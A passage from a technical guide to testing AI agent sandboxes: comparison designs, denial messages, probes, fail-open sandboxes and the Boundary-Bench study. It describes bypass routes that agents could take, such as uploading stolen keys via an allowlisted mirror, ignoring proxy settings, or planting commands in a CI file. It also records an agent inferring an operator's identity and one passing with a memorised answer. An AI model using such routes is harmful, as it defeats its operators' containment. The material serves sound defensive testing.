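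In many comparisons, the hardened arm differs from the permissive one in two ways: its prompt describes the restrictions, and its sandbox enforces them. The prompt can reduce attempts at restricted actions even if the controls do nothing. A two-by-two design separates these effects by testing all four combinations of prompt and sandbox.

Suppose the 100 permissive runs in the first example had neither an announcement nor enforcement, and the 100 hardened runs had both. The testers add two more arms of 100 runs and get these hypothetical results:

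| | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Not announced | 40 runs attempt; harm in 36 | 40 runs attempt; harm in 14 |
| Announced | 12 runs attempt; harm in 11 | 10 runs attempt; harm in 5 |

Enforcement alone reduces harm by 22 percentage points, from 36% to 14%, but only by 6 points, from 11% to 5%, when the prompt also includes the announcement. The announcement alone reduces harm by 25 points, from 36% to 11%, mainly by reducing attempts. Much of the difference in the original comparison therefore came from a few sentences in the prompt.

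Replaying the permissive attempts in the hardened sandbox produced four harmful uploads, but the live agent produced 14 in the arm with unannounced enforcement. In the ten runs that replay missed, the agent tried the outside server, was denied, and then uploaded the file to the mirror.

Published tests often cover only one row of this table. Davidovich and colleagues cover the top row by comparing an unrestricted arm with one whose restrictions are unannounced, so an agent discovers each restriction when an operation fails. Sankar and colleagues cover the bottom row. They use a benchmark that gives the agent a written policy in every arm, and vary whether the guard enforces it. Their agents made 33 forbidden calls despite having the rules. Neither design can show how much announcing the restrictions changes behaviour.

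The announcement should have the same wording wherever it appears, and it should state a rule, such as "do not write outside the workspace". A claim such as "writes outside the workspace will fail" would be false in the arm without enforcement. An agent that tested the claim there would find it false and might then disregard the other restrictions. The announcement may also make an agent suspect a test, particularly if it mentions the planted credential.

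Even if a restriction is unannounced, the agent learns something about the policy as soon as it receives a denial. The wording of the denial determines how much it learns.

### The denial message as a variable

In Davidovich and colleagues' test, the agent received only ordinary system errors. A request to a forbidden website returned a bare HTTP 403, a write to a protected folder returned EROFS, and a privileged operation returned EPERM, the Linux code for "operation not permitted". The researchers found no repeated attempts after EROFS or EPERM, but runs in which the proxy denied a request averaged 10.5 network denials. They couldn't tell from the logs which retries were the agent's own and which were automatic.

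AWS Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, returns an explanation when it blocks an action. In an example in Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, an agent is allowed to post to Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth post receives an HTTP 403 that names the rule, "so the agent knows to wait". Another Amazon tool, Trusted Remote Execution, checks each operation in an agent's script against a policy. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes a denial as an exception that the agent can "observe and reason about".

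Only testing can show whether an agent that knows the rule will wait and then try again. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on tool calls that had exceeded a rate limit. When the message was "Wait before retrying", the agent failed to recover in 89% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to call the named tool again raised the recovery rate by an average of 82 percentage points. Strands Box's messages may work better, but an explanation that is clear to a human can still lead an agent to stop.

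The message an agent receives when a call is denied can affect the result even when the policy and the control stay the same. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that identified the failed rule and gave a hint. The fuller message reduced repeated blocked calls and increased the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48. It raised task success for four of the five models but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. *MetaPermit* (2026), a study of access control for agents, reran the same 70 attack cases with different responses to a denied call. No attacks succeeded with a generic message, and two (2.86%) succeeded with silent denials. Agents also made more tool calls after a silent denial (an average of 5.26, compared with 4.33). Two cases are too few to show that silence is less secure, but the higher number of calls is a reason to treat the message as part of the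 design.

Research on search tools suggests that small differences in wording can have large effects. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) measured how often agents declined to answer when a search tool refused to return results for questions it couldn't support. For two agents that generally heeded refusals, the average was 79.5% with a bare refusal, 83.7% with an explanation and 92.5% with a direct instruction. It fell to 29.2% with a mild warning that left the retrieved passages visible. Another agent, Search-R1, almost never declined and made more searches after a refusal. These agents had no forbidden files or servers to reach, so the percentages don't apply to sandboxes, but a tester could compare the same kinds of messages when a sandbox blocks an upload.

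Some repeated attempts have little to do with the message. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models repeated a failed tool call word for word in 19% of cases once the failure was in their context, although none would have written that call beforehand. Failures in a hardened arm can therefore cause extra attempts by themselves.

The harness also determines where the message appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) compares leaving an error inside the tool's reply with restating it in a separate note in the user's turn. It treats a permission denial as an error the agent can't fix, so the correct response is to stop calling the tool and tell the user. In the running example, that response would be right for the planted credential but too strict for a blocked download, because the agent can use the permitted mirror instead.

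A test of a particular product should use the denial messages that the product will use in its hardened arm. To learn whether a more informative denial helps, testers need another arm with the same controls and different wording. That comparison should include attacks, because a message that names the rule can help a legitimate agent find the mirror but can also reveal to a hijacked one what it has to get around.

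### What to hold fixed

Apart from the restrictions under test, everything that could affect *a* or *s* should be the same in both arms:

| Item | How a difference could mislead |
|---|---|
| Model version | A newer version may make fewer forbidden attempts |
| Harness | It may retry, rewrite or refuse tool calls differently |
| Prompt | One extra sentence can announce a restriction |
| Image (the files and programs each run starts with) | A missing program stops an operation without any denial |
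| Tools | A tool outside the sandbox can provide a way around the controls |
| Time budget | A run may end before the agent reaches the forbidden operation |
| Provider-side filters | The model's provider may refuse a request or give it to another model |

The harness can affect an agent's completion rate more than the restrictions do. When Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna without restrictions, it completed 71.9% of trials in OpenAI's Codex harness and 34.5% in xAI's Grok Build. This 37-point difference is about twice the 18-point drop in Codex under the strictest policy.

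The same researchers froze their software versions before the test, with one exception for Claude Opus 5, which came out later and required a newer version of Claude Code. They used that version for Opus 5 under every policy, so the exception affects comparisons between Opus 5 and other models but not comparisons of Opus 5 across policies.

The same time limit can affect the two arms differently. A hardened run may need more time to build a missing program or find a permitted download, which leaves less for everything else. If fewer hardened runs then reach the point where the agent would read the credential, *a* falls even though the agent's inclinations haven't changed. Testers should give both arms the same generous time limit and report how many runs in each arm hit the limit.

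A provider may change its filters without notice, and testers can't prevent this. They can use the same account and route to the model for the permissive and hardened runs, do both sets during the same period, and record each refusal or substitution. If they alternate between permissive and hardened runs, a change in the provider's service will affect both sets, which makes alternating safer than finishing one set before starting the other.

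Each run also needs to start from a fresh state. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes a test that resets the agent's state between questions and randomises the question order. Before scoring an answer, it checks for signs of a broken environment, such as failed logins. In a sandbox test, testers should set the rules for rejecting a run beforehand and apply them to every arm. Otherwise they may dismiss an inconvenient hardened run as a technical fault but keep a similar permissive one.

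### One restriction or the whole bundle

Changing only one restriction between arms makes its effect easier to identify. Davidovich and colleagues include an arm that removes root access and leaves the network and file system open. Their strictest arm restricts all three, so they attribute its effect to the whole configuration.

Companies generally deploy controls as a bundle, and the controls' effects can overlap. In the running example, a leak occurs only if the agent reads the planted credential and sends it out. Suppose 30 of 100 permissive runs leak it to an outside server. Adding only the block on reads prevents all 30 leaks, and so does adding only the network block. Testing each control separately and summing the results would give 60 prevented leaks, when there were only 30 to prevent. Removing one control at a time from the full bundle would make each appear unnecessary, because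 the remaining control still prevents every leak.

Neither control is redundant if the other might fail. The read control protects the key if someone adds an unsafe destination to the allowlist, and the network control protects it if the agent finds an unprotected copy. To see this, testers need to add each restriction separately to the permissive arm and also remove each one separately from the full bundle. With the running example's three restrictions, this takes eight arms, which cover every possible combination: the permissive arm, the full bundle, three arms with one restriction and three with two. Ten restrictions would have 1,024 combinations, so testers with a larger policy have to choose which ones to run.

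One restriction can also make another more important. An agent that can't install a library in the system folders may try to download a different build from the internet, making more forbidden network attempts than it would under the network rule alone. Testing each rule separately would miss these extra attempts.

It makes sense to compare the permissive arm first with the full bundle, which is the configuration people will use, and then to remove individual controls that seem to matter or get in the way of useful work. Testers can replay recorded operations to choose which controls to remove. If the network and read controls would each deny an operation in the same leak, that pair is worth testing in additional arms.

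### Allowing for chance

Two runs with the same setup can take different paths. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes three runs in which a Claude Sonnet agent examined the same record with a negative price. The agent quarantined the record each time, and in one run it also called a simulated tool that refers the case to a person. If a policy had forbidden that call, one of the three runs would have included a forbidden attempt, even though the agent's decision about the record was the same in all three.

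Choosing the most probable word at each step reduces variation between runs but may not remove it, as Jing's repeated judgements showed. One run per arm therefore can't establish that a restriction changed the agent. Sankar and colleagues ran each customer-service task once per arm, with random sampling and a simulated customer. They acknowledge that their arms could diverge before the guard denied anything.

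The simplest way to measure the noise is to run two sets of permissive trials, label one "hardened", and analyse them as in the real comparison. Any difference must come from chance or a fault in the procedure. If 40% of trials contain a forbidden attempt and the trials are independent, two permissive sets of 100 trials will differ by up to about 14 points in 95% of comparisons. A fall from 40% to 30% in the real comparison would therefore be weak evidence of a change in the agent. A difference much larger than 14 points between the two permissive sets would suggest a mistake, such as files left over from earlier trials.

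Testers should run each task the same number of times in both arms and calculate the difference between arms for each task. Some repositories give the agent many reasons to use the network and others give it none, so if the permissive arm happened to contain more of the former, it would have more forbidden attempts regardless of the sandbox. Pairing the runs by task removes that imbalance and shows whether a fall in harm occurred across many tasks or in one.

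Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for the same number of independent runs. Suppose the 100 permissive runs consist of 20 tasks with five runs each. If all 100 runs were independent, an attempt rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. But if the agent always made an attempt in eight tasks and never in the other 12, the runs would amount to only 20 independent observations, and the margin would be about 21 points.

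Resampling by task takes this into account. A program draws 20 tasks at random from the original 20, allowing repeats. It then calculates the difference in harm between the two arms, using every run of each drawn task. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. Davidovich and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions of a related method to estimate how much their restrictions increased costs. Resampling cannot account for kinds of task that the test left out, and it works poorly with only a few tasks or no harmful runs.

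When no harmful events occur, it is better to calculate the upper bound directly. Suppose none of 60 independent hardened runs ends in harm. If the true probability of harm per run were *p*, the probability of seeing no harm in 60 runs would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 4.9%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without harm.

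The bound is weaker if the runs are not independent. If the 60 runs came from 20 tasks, and the three runs of each task always had the same outcome, there would be only 20 independent results, and the upper bound would be about 14%. That bound would still apply only to tasks like those in the test, with the same agent and the same type of attack.

A low rate of harm is also weak evidence that the controls work if the agent rarely tests them. Suppose the agent made a forbidden attempt in only six of the 60 runs, and the controls stopped all six. The upper bound on harm per run is still about 5%, but the upper bound on *s* is 39%. Controls that let through more than a third of attempts could have produced the same result. Another 60 runs might add only six more attempts, whereas a script can try hundreds of forbidden operations without relying on an agent to choose them.

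## Configuration reviews and scripted probes

Before the first agent run, testers can read the sandbox's settings and run a script that tries forbidden and permitted operations. Both checks are quick and can catch a fault that would spoil every run in the hardened arm.

### Grading a sandbox from its description

In March 2026 the developer georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published a scheme for grading sandboxes. It has seven layers: isolation from the host computer, limits on resources such as memory, the file system, the network, credentials, rules about actions (such as a ban on deleting production systems), and logging. Each layer gets a grade from 0 to 4 for strength, and another from 0 to 3 for how finely it can distinguish between operations. For the network layer, the strength grades look like this:

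| Strength | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Open network |
| 1 | The agent's programs can ignore the control | Proxy address in an environment variable |
| 2 | A separate program enforces the rule, and the operator can still change it | Proxy that receives all traffic, whatever the program's settings |
| 3 | The operating system's core enforces the rule for the whole session | Network filter in the operating system |
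| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

The proxy in the running example could earn a 1 or a 2. If it is set only through an environment variable, a named setting that programs read when they start, a program can ignore the setting and connect directly. The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives this arrangement a 1 however sophisticated the proxy is. A reviewer who read the configuration would see the weakness, but a test script that used an ordinary download program would probably miss it, because the program would follow the setting and the proxy would refuse the request.

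A strength grade describes how hard a control is to get around, but a strong control can protect the wrong thing. georgebuilds gives Claude Code's file-system controls a 3 for strength, although the default rules let an agent read almost the whole computer. A read-only mount would get the same grade even if it covered the wrong folder.

The guide treats grades based only on documents and source code as preliminary, and recommends hands-on tests for any grade of 3 or 4. The chief executive of the software company Coder notes in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that nearly all the published grades are based on documentation. The project has scored 26 products and supplies a probe for checking them, which may lead to better evidence.

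No product does well on every layer, so georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher grade at each layer. This assumes that the products still work when run together and that each covers all of the agent's processes, which someone has to check by running the combination.

Agents on Anthropic's platform run as root with full access to the files in their sandbox. LatticeFlow's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)* automatically checks whether the sandbox confines both powers. It fetches the environment's configuration from Anthropic and relies on a single setting, the environment's type. If the type is "cloud", the check gives full marks for both, because Anthropic guarantees the boundary. If it is "self-hosted", the check raises an error, because LatticeFlow considers that only a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) could verify the isolation.

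The error is sensible, but the full marks don't come from a test either. LatticeFlow trusts Anthropic's guarantee, which may be reasonable, so every cloud environment gets full marks. If both arms of the bug-fixing test ran in Anthropic's cloud, both would pass, although only one has any of the three controls. The check is more useful for detecting when somebody moves an agent to a self-hosted environment.

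For a broader review, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 yes-or-no questions for people who build tests of AI agents. One group concerns sandbox permissions, such as unnecessary root access or an open internet connection. The last group calls for adversarial trial runs before release. Wang and colleagues also use programs that scan for known faults, but found that fixed rules miss many errors of logic.

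### What a setting proves

A setting is evidence that somebody asked for a restriction, but it can easily have no effect. GitLab's Duo Agent Platform, for example, runs agents on a project's code, and a configuration file in the project lists the domains they may and may not contact. GitLab reads this file only from the project's default branch, usually the main version of the code. If a developer blocks a domain on another branch, agents can still reach it until somebody merges the change into the default branch.

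A setting elsewhere can also override the configuration file. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that administrators can choose a strict mode that ignores any domains the project has allowed. If the image doesn't contain the sandbox software, none of the network settings apply.

Running an operation gives stronger evidence than reviewing the configuration, but about a narrower question. If a script tries to contact a forbidden server and the proxy refuses, the rule was in force for that program's request at that moment. The script can't try every server on the internet, but a reviewer can read the allowlist and see every destination it permits.

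GitLab, for instance, offers an optional list of more than 100 recommended domains, including code-hosting sites and cloud storage. It warns that someone could use these destinations to take data out of the environment. A script that tried to contact a made-up attacker's domain would be denied and miss the problem. Testers should therefore read the list to find the risky destinations, then run operations to confirm that the sandbox follows it.

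### Three kinds of probe

A probe is a script that tries an operation to check whether a control allows or denies it. A direct probe tries a forbidden operation in the most obvious way, and the control should deny it. A bypass-resistance probe tries the same operation from a child process (a program that another program started) or by an alternative route, and the control should still deny it. An enablement probe tries a permitted operation, which should work.

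| Rule | Direct probe | Bypass-resistance probe | Enablement probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No writes outside the workspace | Add a line to the shell's start-up file | Try the same write from a program that the build tool starts | Edit a source file |
| Network access only to the package mirror | Contact the outside server with the normal settings | Contact it from a program that ignores the proxy settings | Download a library from the mirror |
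| No reading of the planted credential | Open the key file | Open it under another path name | Open an ordinary project file |

NVIDIA claims that operating-system controls hold however a process starts, and bypass-resistance probes check whether this is true of a particular sandbox. Enablement probes should include the borderline operations that the testers have decided to allow. For example, GitLab's sandbox permits writes to the temporary folder, so its enablement probes should include such a write.

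Like an agent's forbidden operations, a probe of a forbidden operation is informative only if it can succeed in the permissive arm:

| | Succeeds in the hardened arm | Fails in the hardened arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds in the permissive arm** | The control is missing or doesn't cover this route | The control probably denied it; the enforcement log can confirm this |
| **Fails in the permissive arm** | The probe is unreliable, or the arms differ in some unintended way | The result says nothing about the control |

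Suppose the testers create the planted credential as root and leave it readable only by root. The agent's ordinary account can't open the file in either arm, so the direct probe fails in both. A tester who looked only at the hardened arm would conclude that the credential control works, whether or not it does. The testers can fix this by making the file readable by the agent's account and rerunning the probe in both arms.

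OpenParallax, a small agent project, runs start-up checks (*Canary Probe Verification*) that could report a block the sandbox didn't cause. One of its Linux probes tries to read the system's password file, /etc/shadow. Ordinary Linux accounts normally can't read that file, so unless the agent ran as root, the probe would report "blocked" even without a sandbox. OpenParallax also counts any error consistent with enforcement as a block.

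A failure that occurs only in the hardened arm may still have another cause, such as a missing program. GitLab notes that the smallest images may lack curl, which many scripts use to make web requests.

If an enablement probe, which tries a permitted operation, succeeds in the permissive arm but fails in the hardened one, the cause is usually an overly strict control. If it fails in both, as it did in the worked log because test data was missing, the testers should fix the set-up before they blame the policy.

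### A suite of 51 tests

In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 tests for systems that run code written by language models and tried the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in a container under an ordinary user account and blocks network traffic except to a few internal addresses.

| Category | Tests | Examples | Result on Dyff |
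|---|---|---|---|
| System information | 10 | Environment variables, running processes | Most of it readable |
| Directories and file details | 9 | Lists of files, owners, permissions | Readable |
| Changes to files | 17 | Create, delete, overwrite, change owner | Writes possible only in two system folders, /proc and /tmp |
| External communication | 8 | Web requests, email, cloud storage | Denied |
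| Dangerous operations | 7 | Root access, filling the disk, shutdown | Denied |

The tests largely confirmed that Dyff's controls worked, but also showed that code in the container could read environment variables containing keys, internet addresses and hashes (short codes computed from other data). This led to a review of whether the container needed those variables. The finding also matters for the credential rule in the running example, because protecting the key file does not protect a copy of the key in an environment variable.

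Counts of exposed files were less informative. A scan found 5,901 writable files, but the account could write only in /proc, which mostly contains information about running processes, and /tmp, which holds temporary files. The risk depended on whether either folder offered a way to affect the host, and Rabin and colleagues found no easy way.

They also ran tests directly on a research laptop, which served as a permissive arm. All the external communication tests succeeded there, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. These operations failed on Dyff, which is good evidence that Dyff's environment prevents them. The laptop and Dyff differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which control was responsible.

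Some of the other denials are harder to interpret because a test counted as "denied" if it either met a permission error or didn't return the expected result. On Dyff, the test that reads temperature and fan sensors was counted as denied, but a cloud machine may have no such sensors.

Rabin and colleagues used safer substitutes for many of the riskier operations. They checked whether the account had permission to change a file instead of changing it, and treated blocked network access as a sign that a flood of web requests would fail. They acknowledge that such substitutes can't guarantee what the real operation would do. For instance, Jing's Windows sandbox allowed a deletion that was impossible in the model of that sandbox. Testers can attempt a real deletion on a worthless file planted in a disposable environment with outer containment.

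The researchers wrote the tests by hand after trying to generate them with Code Llama, Meta's 2023 family of coding models. On average, only 16.47% of the generated code was valid as written, and many of the valid tests still wouldn't run properly. Newer models would almost certainly do better, but someone would still have to decide what each test's failure meant.

### Getting the result out of the sandbox

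ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* runs inside a sandbox and reports which of the machine's resources it can reach. A user can run it by hand in a container. To test a coding agent's built-in sandbox, the user asks the agent to run it. The agent then runs the probe through the same harness and tools as its own commands, so the probe should be subject to the same restrictions.

The disadvantage is that the agent handles the report. ControlPlane states that the tool doesn't cover an agent that intercepts the output and rewrites it. An agent might also shorten a long report and leave out the one line that matters, without intending to deceive. The tool also tries to save the report as a file, but an agent with write access could alter that too.

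One task searches the file system for Unix sockets, special files that programs on the same machine use to communicate. A socket can connect a sandboxed program to a service outside the sandbox. A quick mode creates another gap by skipping folders that are slow to search and probably contain nothing interesting, and ControlPlane warns that it may miss sockets there. The quick mode is acceptable for a first look, but the hardened arm needs at least one full search.

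With an independent record, testers don't have to trust the agent. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) compared several sandbox configurations, using a separate server to play the attacker. The server logged every attempt to send it data by web request, so the testers could confirm whether a theft had succeeded.

The testers need to check this server beforehand, as with any other recorder. They can send it a harmless message from the permissive sandbox and confirm that it arrives.

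The result also goes out of date. If an update changes how the agent starts its commands, a rule that worked last month may no longer apply. ControlPlane reruns its program to track changes in agent products, and testers should do the same whenever they update the harness, the image or the sandbox software.

### When the sandbox doesn't start

A system fails open if it continues without a control it could not set up, and fails closed if it stops instead. GitLab's agent sandbox fails open by default. The sandbox needs its software in the image, a session on one of GitLab's runners (the machines that run jobs), and permission to create Linux namespaces, which give a process its own view of the system. If any of these is missing, the job runs without the sandbox, and the network policy doesn't apply.

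The agent can finish its work normally, so the only sign of a problem is a warning in the job log. Enablement probes would all pass. GitLab therefore recommends testing the rules with a job that prints its own evidence. A direct probe in that job would reveal the problem because the forbidden operation would succeed. The printout has the same weakness as ControlPlane's report, so it's worth comparing with an outside record.

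Stricter settings can cause the sandbox to fail. GitLab's standard image runs as root, while its hardened image uses an ordinary account, so the sandbox in the hardened image works only if the machine lets ordinary accounts create namespaces. On a machine that forbids this, a team could lose the sandbox by switching to the hardened image. Taking the higher grade at each layer, as georgebuilds recommends, would still show this change as an improvement.

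Administrators can set GitLab to fail closed, so that a job stops if the sandbox cannot start. Projects can't turn this requirement off in their configuration file. However, GitLab enforces it by checking for a command called `srt`, and a project that uses its own image or set-up script controls which program has that name. GitLab acknowledges that it cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, it suggests limiting outbound traffic with a firewall on the machine itself, which would still apply if the sandbox failed.

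If the sandbox fails open during a comparison, some runs in the hardened arm take place without enforcement. In the earlier hypothetical results with unannounced restrictions, harm occurred in 36% of runs without enforcement and 14% with it. If the sandbox failed to start in 25 of 100 hardened runs, the expected rate of harm in that arm would be 19.5%. The testers would underestimate how well the controls work, and might spend days looking for a bypass that didn't exist.

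Every hardened run should start with direct probes, made from the agent's account and through its harness, and should stop if any forbidden operation succeeds. Boundary-Bench, a test of coding agents, includes pre-flight checks. Some evaluations have given agents internet access by mistake, and one request to a forbidden test server is an easy way to catch that. A stopped run should be recorded as "not run", because counting it as a run without harm would make a sandbox that never started look perfectly safe.

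A skipped probe shouldn't count as a pass either. OpenParallax marks a sandbox as "verified" if at least one probe ran and none found a gap. On Windows, the only probe that runs checks whether the agent can start another program. If the sandbox blocks that, OpenParallax reports it as verified without having tested access to files or the network. For the bug-fixing test, a direct probe of each of the three rules should finish before the agent starts.

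### What probes miss

Probes test only the operations that testers thought to list. The agent that explored its sandbox in AISI's experiment also inferred one human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some research activities, although AISI had taken steps to prevent this. If the agent pieced the information together from files it was allowed to read, the sandbox could have passed every direct probe. The testers would have needed to list identifying the operator as something to prevent, and it's hard to write a script that attempts it.

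A harmful sequence may consist entirely of permitted steps. GitLab's sandbox lets an agent write in the project's working directory, which contains the configuration file. Set-up commands in that file run before the sandbox starts and can read the access tokens of whoever launched the job. An agent could add a command to the file, a person could merge the change without noticing it, and the next job would run the command outside the sandbox. A probe of the first step would correctly show that the agent may edit project files. GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve changes to the configuration file, which would stop the sequence at the merge.

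Allowed services can also complete a sequence. GitLab warns that an agent that takes over a service on the allowlist can use that service's own connections. For example, the sandbox may block the agent's direct requests to the outside server while the package mirror can still reach it. Wang and colleagues likewise say of agent tests that a flaw that is harmless alone can become serious when combined with another. Testers can't script every combination, but they can script a few sequences that are important under the threat statement, such as reading the planted credential, copying it into a project file and uploading the file to the mirror.

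Probes also do not measure what agents attempt, so the share of probes that a sandbox denies is a poor estimate of the share of agents' attempts that it would stop. If a script tries to upload a file to ten destinations and the proxy blocks all but the package mirror, the sandbox has denied 90% of the probes. In the earlier upload example, agents in the hardened arm tried the outside server and the mirror five times each, so the same proxy stopped only half of their attempts. Adding another 90 blocked destinations to the script would raise the share of probes denied to 99%, but the proxy would still stop half of the agents' attempts.

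## Agents doing ordinary work under tighter policies

Probes can show that a permitted download works, but not what an agent does when its usual way of installing a program fails. It may find another way, run out of time or submit a wrong answer. Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench to measure this. It gives coding agents the same ordinary tasks under increasingly strict policies, then compares how many tasks they complete and how much they spend. Earlier studies of defences such as CaMeL and Progent each measured the drawbacks of a single configuration. Davidovich and colleagues work for Accomplish AI, which also paid for the model calls and cloud machines.

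### Agents, tasks and policies

The 89 tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line jobs such as compiling the SQLite database program or setting up a server for code. Each task has a reference solution and a grading script. Version 2.1 repairs 28 of the tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine tasks relied on outside software or data that had changed since the release, and eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the repairs raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points.

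Each of the 12 agents pairs one model with one harness. OpenAI's three models run in Codex, Anthropic's four in Claude Code, and xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax M3 run in Terminus-2, a harness that works with models from different companies. Every agent tries every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 267 trials per agent per policy and 9,612 overall.

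| Policy | Network | Files | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Open | Writable | Root |
| Non-root | Open | No added restrictions | Ordinary user |
| Strictest | 205 listed domains and the harness's own provider | Read-only outside the workspace, temporary folders and harness folders | Ordinary user with no way back to root |

The researchers adapted the list of domains from the default for Claude Code on the web. The 36 reference solutions that need the network use 30 domains in total, and only nine of those were on the list. The researchers left the other 21 off because adding them would have tailored the policy to the test.

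Before each run, probes check that the restrictions are active and that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the attempt and start again in a fresh sandbox. They also replace trials spoiled by a provider or harness malfunction, but never rerun a scored trial. Grading takes place outside the sandbox, and an agent that runs out of time can still pass if it has already done the work.

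The results from the permissive sandbox look plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol passes 83.9% of its trials there, close to the roughly 84% to 87% it scores with other agent software in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026).

The agents receive only ordinary system errors, and the same policy might interfere less with their work if the denial messages were better. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a message that names the source of the refusal and states that the action didn't happen. The paper calls it an open question whether models would then stop trying other versions of the action.

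### Are the tasks still possible?

A strict policy can make a task impossible, and a failure on an impossible task says nothing about the agent. Davidovich and colleagues therefore audited the benchmark before interpreting any results:

1. They ran each reference solution under the strictest policy. Fifty of the 89 still passed.
2. Where the reference solution failed, they tried to write another that used only permitted operations. They succeeded for 32 tasks.
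3. They examined the remaining seven and concluded that the policy forbids something each task requires.
4. They looked for trials in which the agent had done the work but the grader failed it, and repaired five graders.

Many of the 32 new solutions install software inside the workspace instead of system-wide. Others download the same material from a permitted site. For example, one reference solution downloads an R package from CRAN, the main archive for the R language, which isn't a permitted site. The new solution downloads identical source code from a copy on GitHub and compiles it in the workspace.

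Six of the seven impossible tasks require a change to a protected folder, such as installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh, count-dataset-tokens, needs a particular file from Hugging Face, a model- and data-sharing site that the policy blocks. Adding Hugging Face to the allowed sites for this task would have defeated the purpose of a fixed list.

A new solution shows that a task is possible, but an agent may still be unlikely to find it. The people who wrote these solutions knew the policy and could read the reference solution. To set up the code server without root, they wrote their own login service, which accepts a user who has no account on the machine. In another task, they downloaded a model's files from an old Amazon storage address because Hugging Face was blocked. An agent would have to discover the restriction and find a similar workaround before its time ran out.

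### Repairing the graders

In the SQLite task, the agent has to build SQLite in a named workspace folder and make it available as a command. The original grader looked for that command only in the standard locations, which an agent without root can't change, so it marked every hardened trial as failed, including those where the agent had built SQLite correctly. The repaired grader also checks the workspace.

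| Task | Permissive arm, original grader | Strictest policy, original grader | Strictest policy, repaired grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| sqlite-with-gcov | 97.2% | 0% | 80.6% |
| adaptive-rejection-sampler | 61.1% | 0% | 19.4% |
| configure-git-webserver | 58.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| mcmc-sampling-stan | 88.9% | 0% | 0% |
| make-doom-for-mips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage covers 36 trials. For SQLite, the original grader would have shown a loss of 97.2 percentage points, but the loss is only 16.6 when the grader checks the right location. The researchers applied the repaired graders to every arm. They limited the repairs to adding acceptable locations or settings and did not change the checks on the work itself.

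The statistics task mcmc-sampling-stan is a harder case. Every agent installed the software, and nearly all the trials produced correct estimates, but the agents put the software where a new R session couldn't find it. The researchers count these as genuine failures. That seems fair, since a user who opened R would have the same problem as the grader.

Narrow graders are common in coding benchmarks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that a revision of SWE-Bench Pro changed 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests required details that the task didn't specify. Such tests penalise unusual solutions, which is a bigger problem in a sandbox comparison than on an ordinary leaderboard because the restrictions force agents to use unusual solutions only in the hardened arm.

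### A pass without the work

Graders can also be too lenient. In one hardened trial of count-dataset-tokens, the proxy denied the agent's request for the data, and the agent never counted any tokens. It still passed because it submitted the correct answer, 79586, and the grader checked only for that number. Davidovich and colleagues found 13 passes of this kind. They suggest that the model may have seen the answer in training, but there isn't enough information in the records to determine how it got the answer.

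The published success rates imply 18 passes on the seven tasks that the policy was supposed to make impossible. The 13 known answers account for all but five, which came from trials with incomplete records. Grok 4.5 has five of the 18 passes. Each agent tried count-dataset-tokens three times, so that task can account for at most three of Grok 4.5's passes, and at least two must come from the tasks that require changes to protected folders. Either the graders for those tasks accepted work that didn't meet the instructions, or the tasks were possible after all.

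The audit was better suited to finding wrongful failures than wrongful passes, because it started from trials the grader had rejected. To look for wrongful passes, testers can give the grader a deliberately wrong result. *Veritas* (2026) did this with 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version, and found six whose graders accepted a defective output. In a security comparison, a lenient grader could make a restriction seem not to hinder agents, because they would pass even without the blocked resource.

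### What the audit changes

The published rates are shares of a known number of trials, so we can calculate how many successes the agents would have lost to each fault. Across all 12 agents, 2,360 of the 3,204 permissive trials passed, compared with 1,903 under the strictest policy, a fall of 457 successes, or 14.3 percentage points.

| Reason for the lost successes | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
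| The policy made the task impossible | 203 | 44% |
| The original grader rejected valid work | 36 | 8% |
| Agents failed tasks that were still possible | 218 | 48% |

The policy or the graders caused more than half of the apparent loss, which would have been blamed on the agents without the audit. The impossible tasks still matter to a company deciding whether to adopt the policy, because its employees may need to do such work, but they don't help the company choose between agents.

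Jing had to make a similar correction on Windows. A model of the sandbox had misclassified some read-only commands as writes, producing five denials that the real sandbox wouldn't have made. Removing those denials raised the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 79.6% to 88.9%.

### Success and cost under the strictest policy

Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy than in the permissive arm. The table shows how many percentage points each agent's success rate fell and how much its cost rose, first for all 89 tasks and then for the 82 that were still possible.

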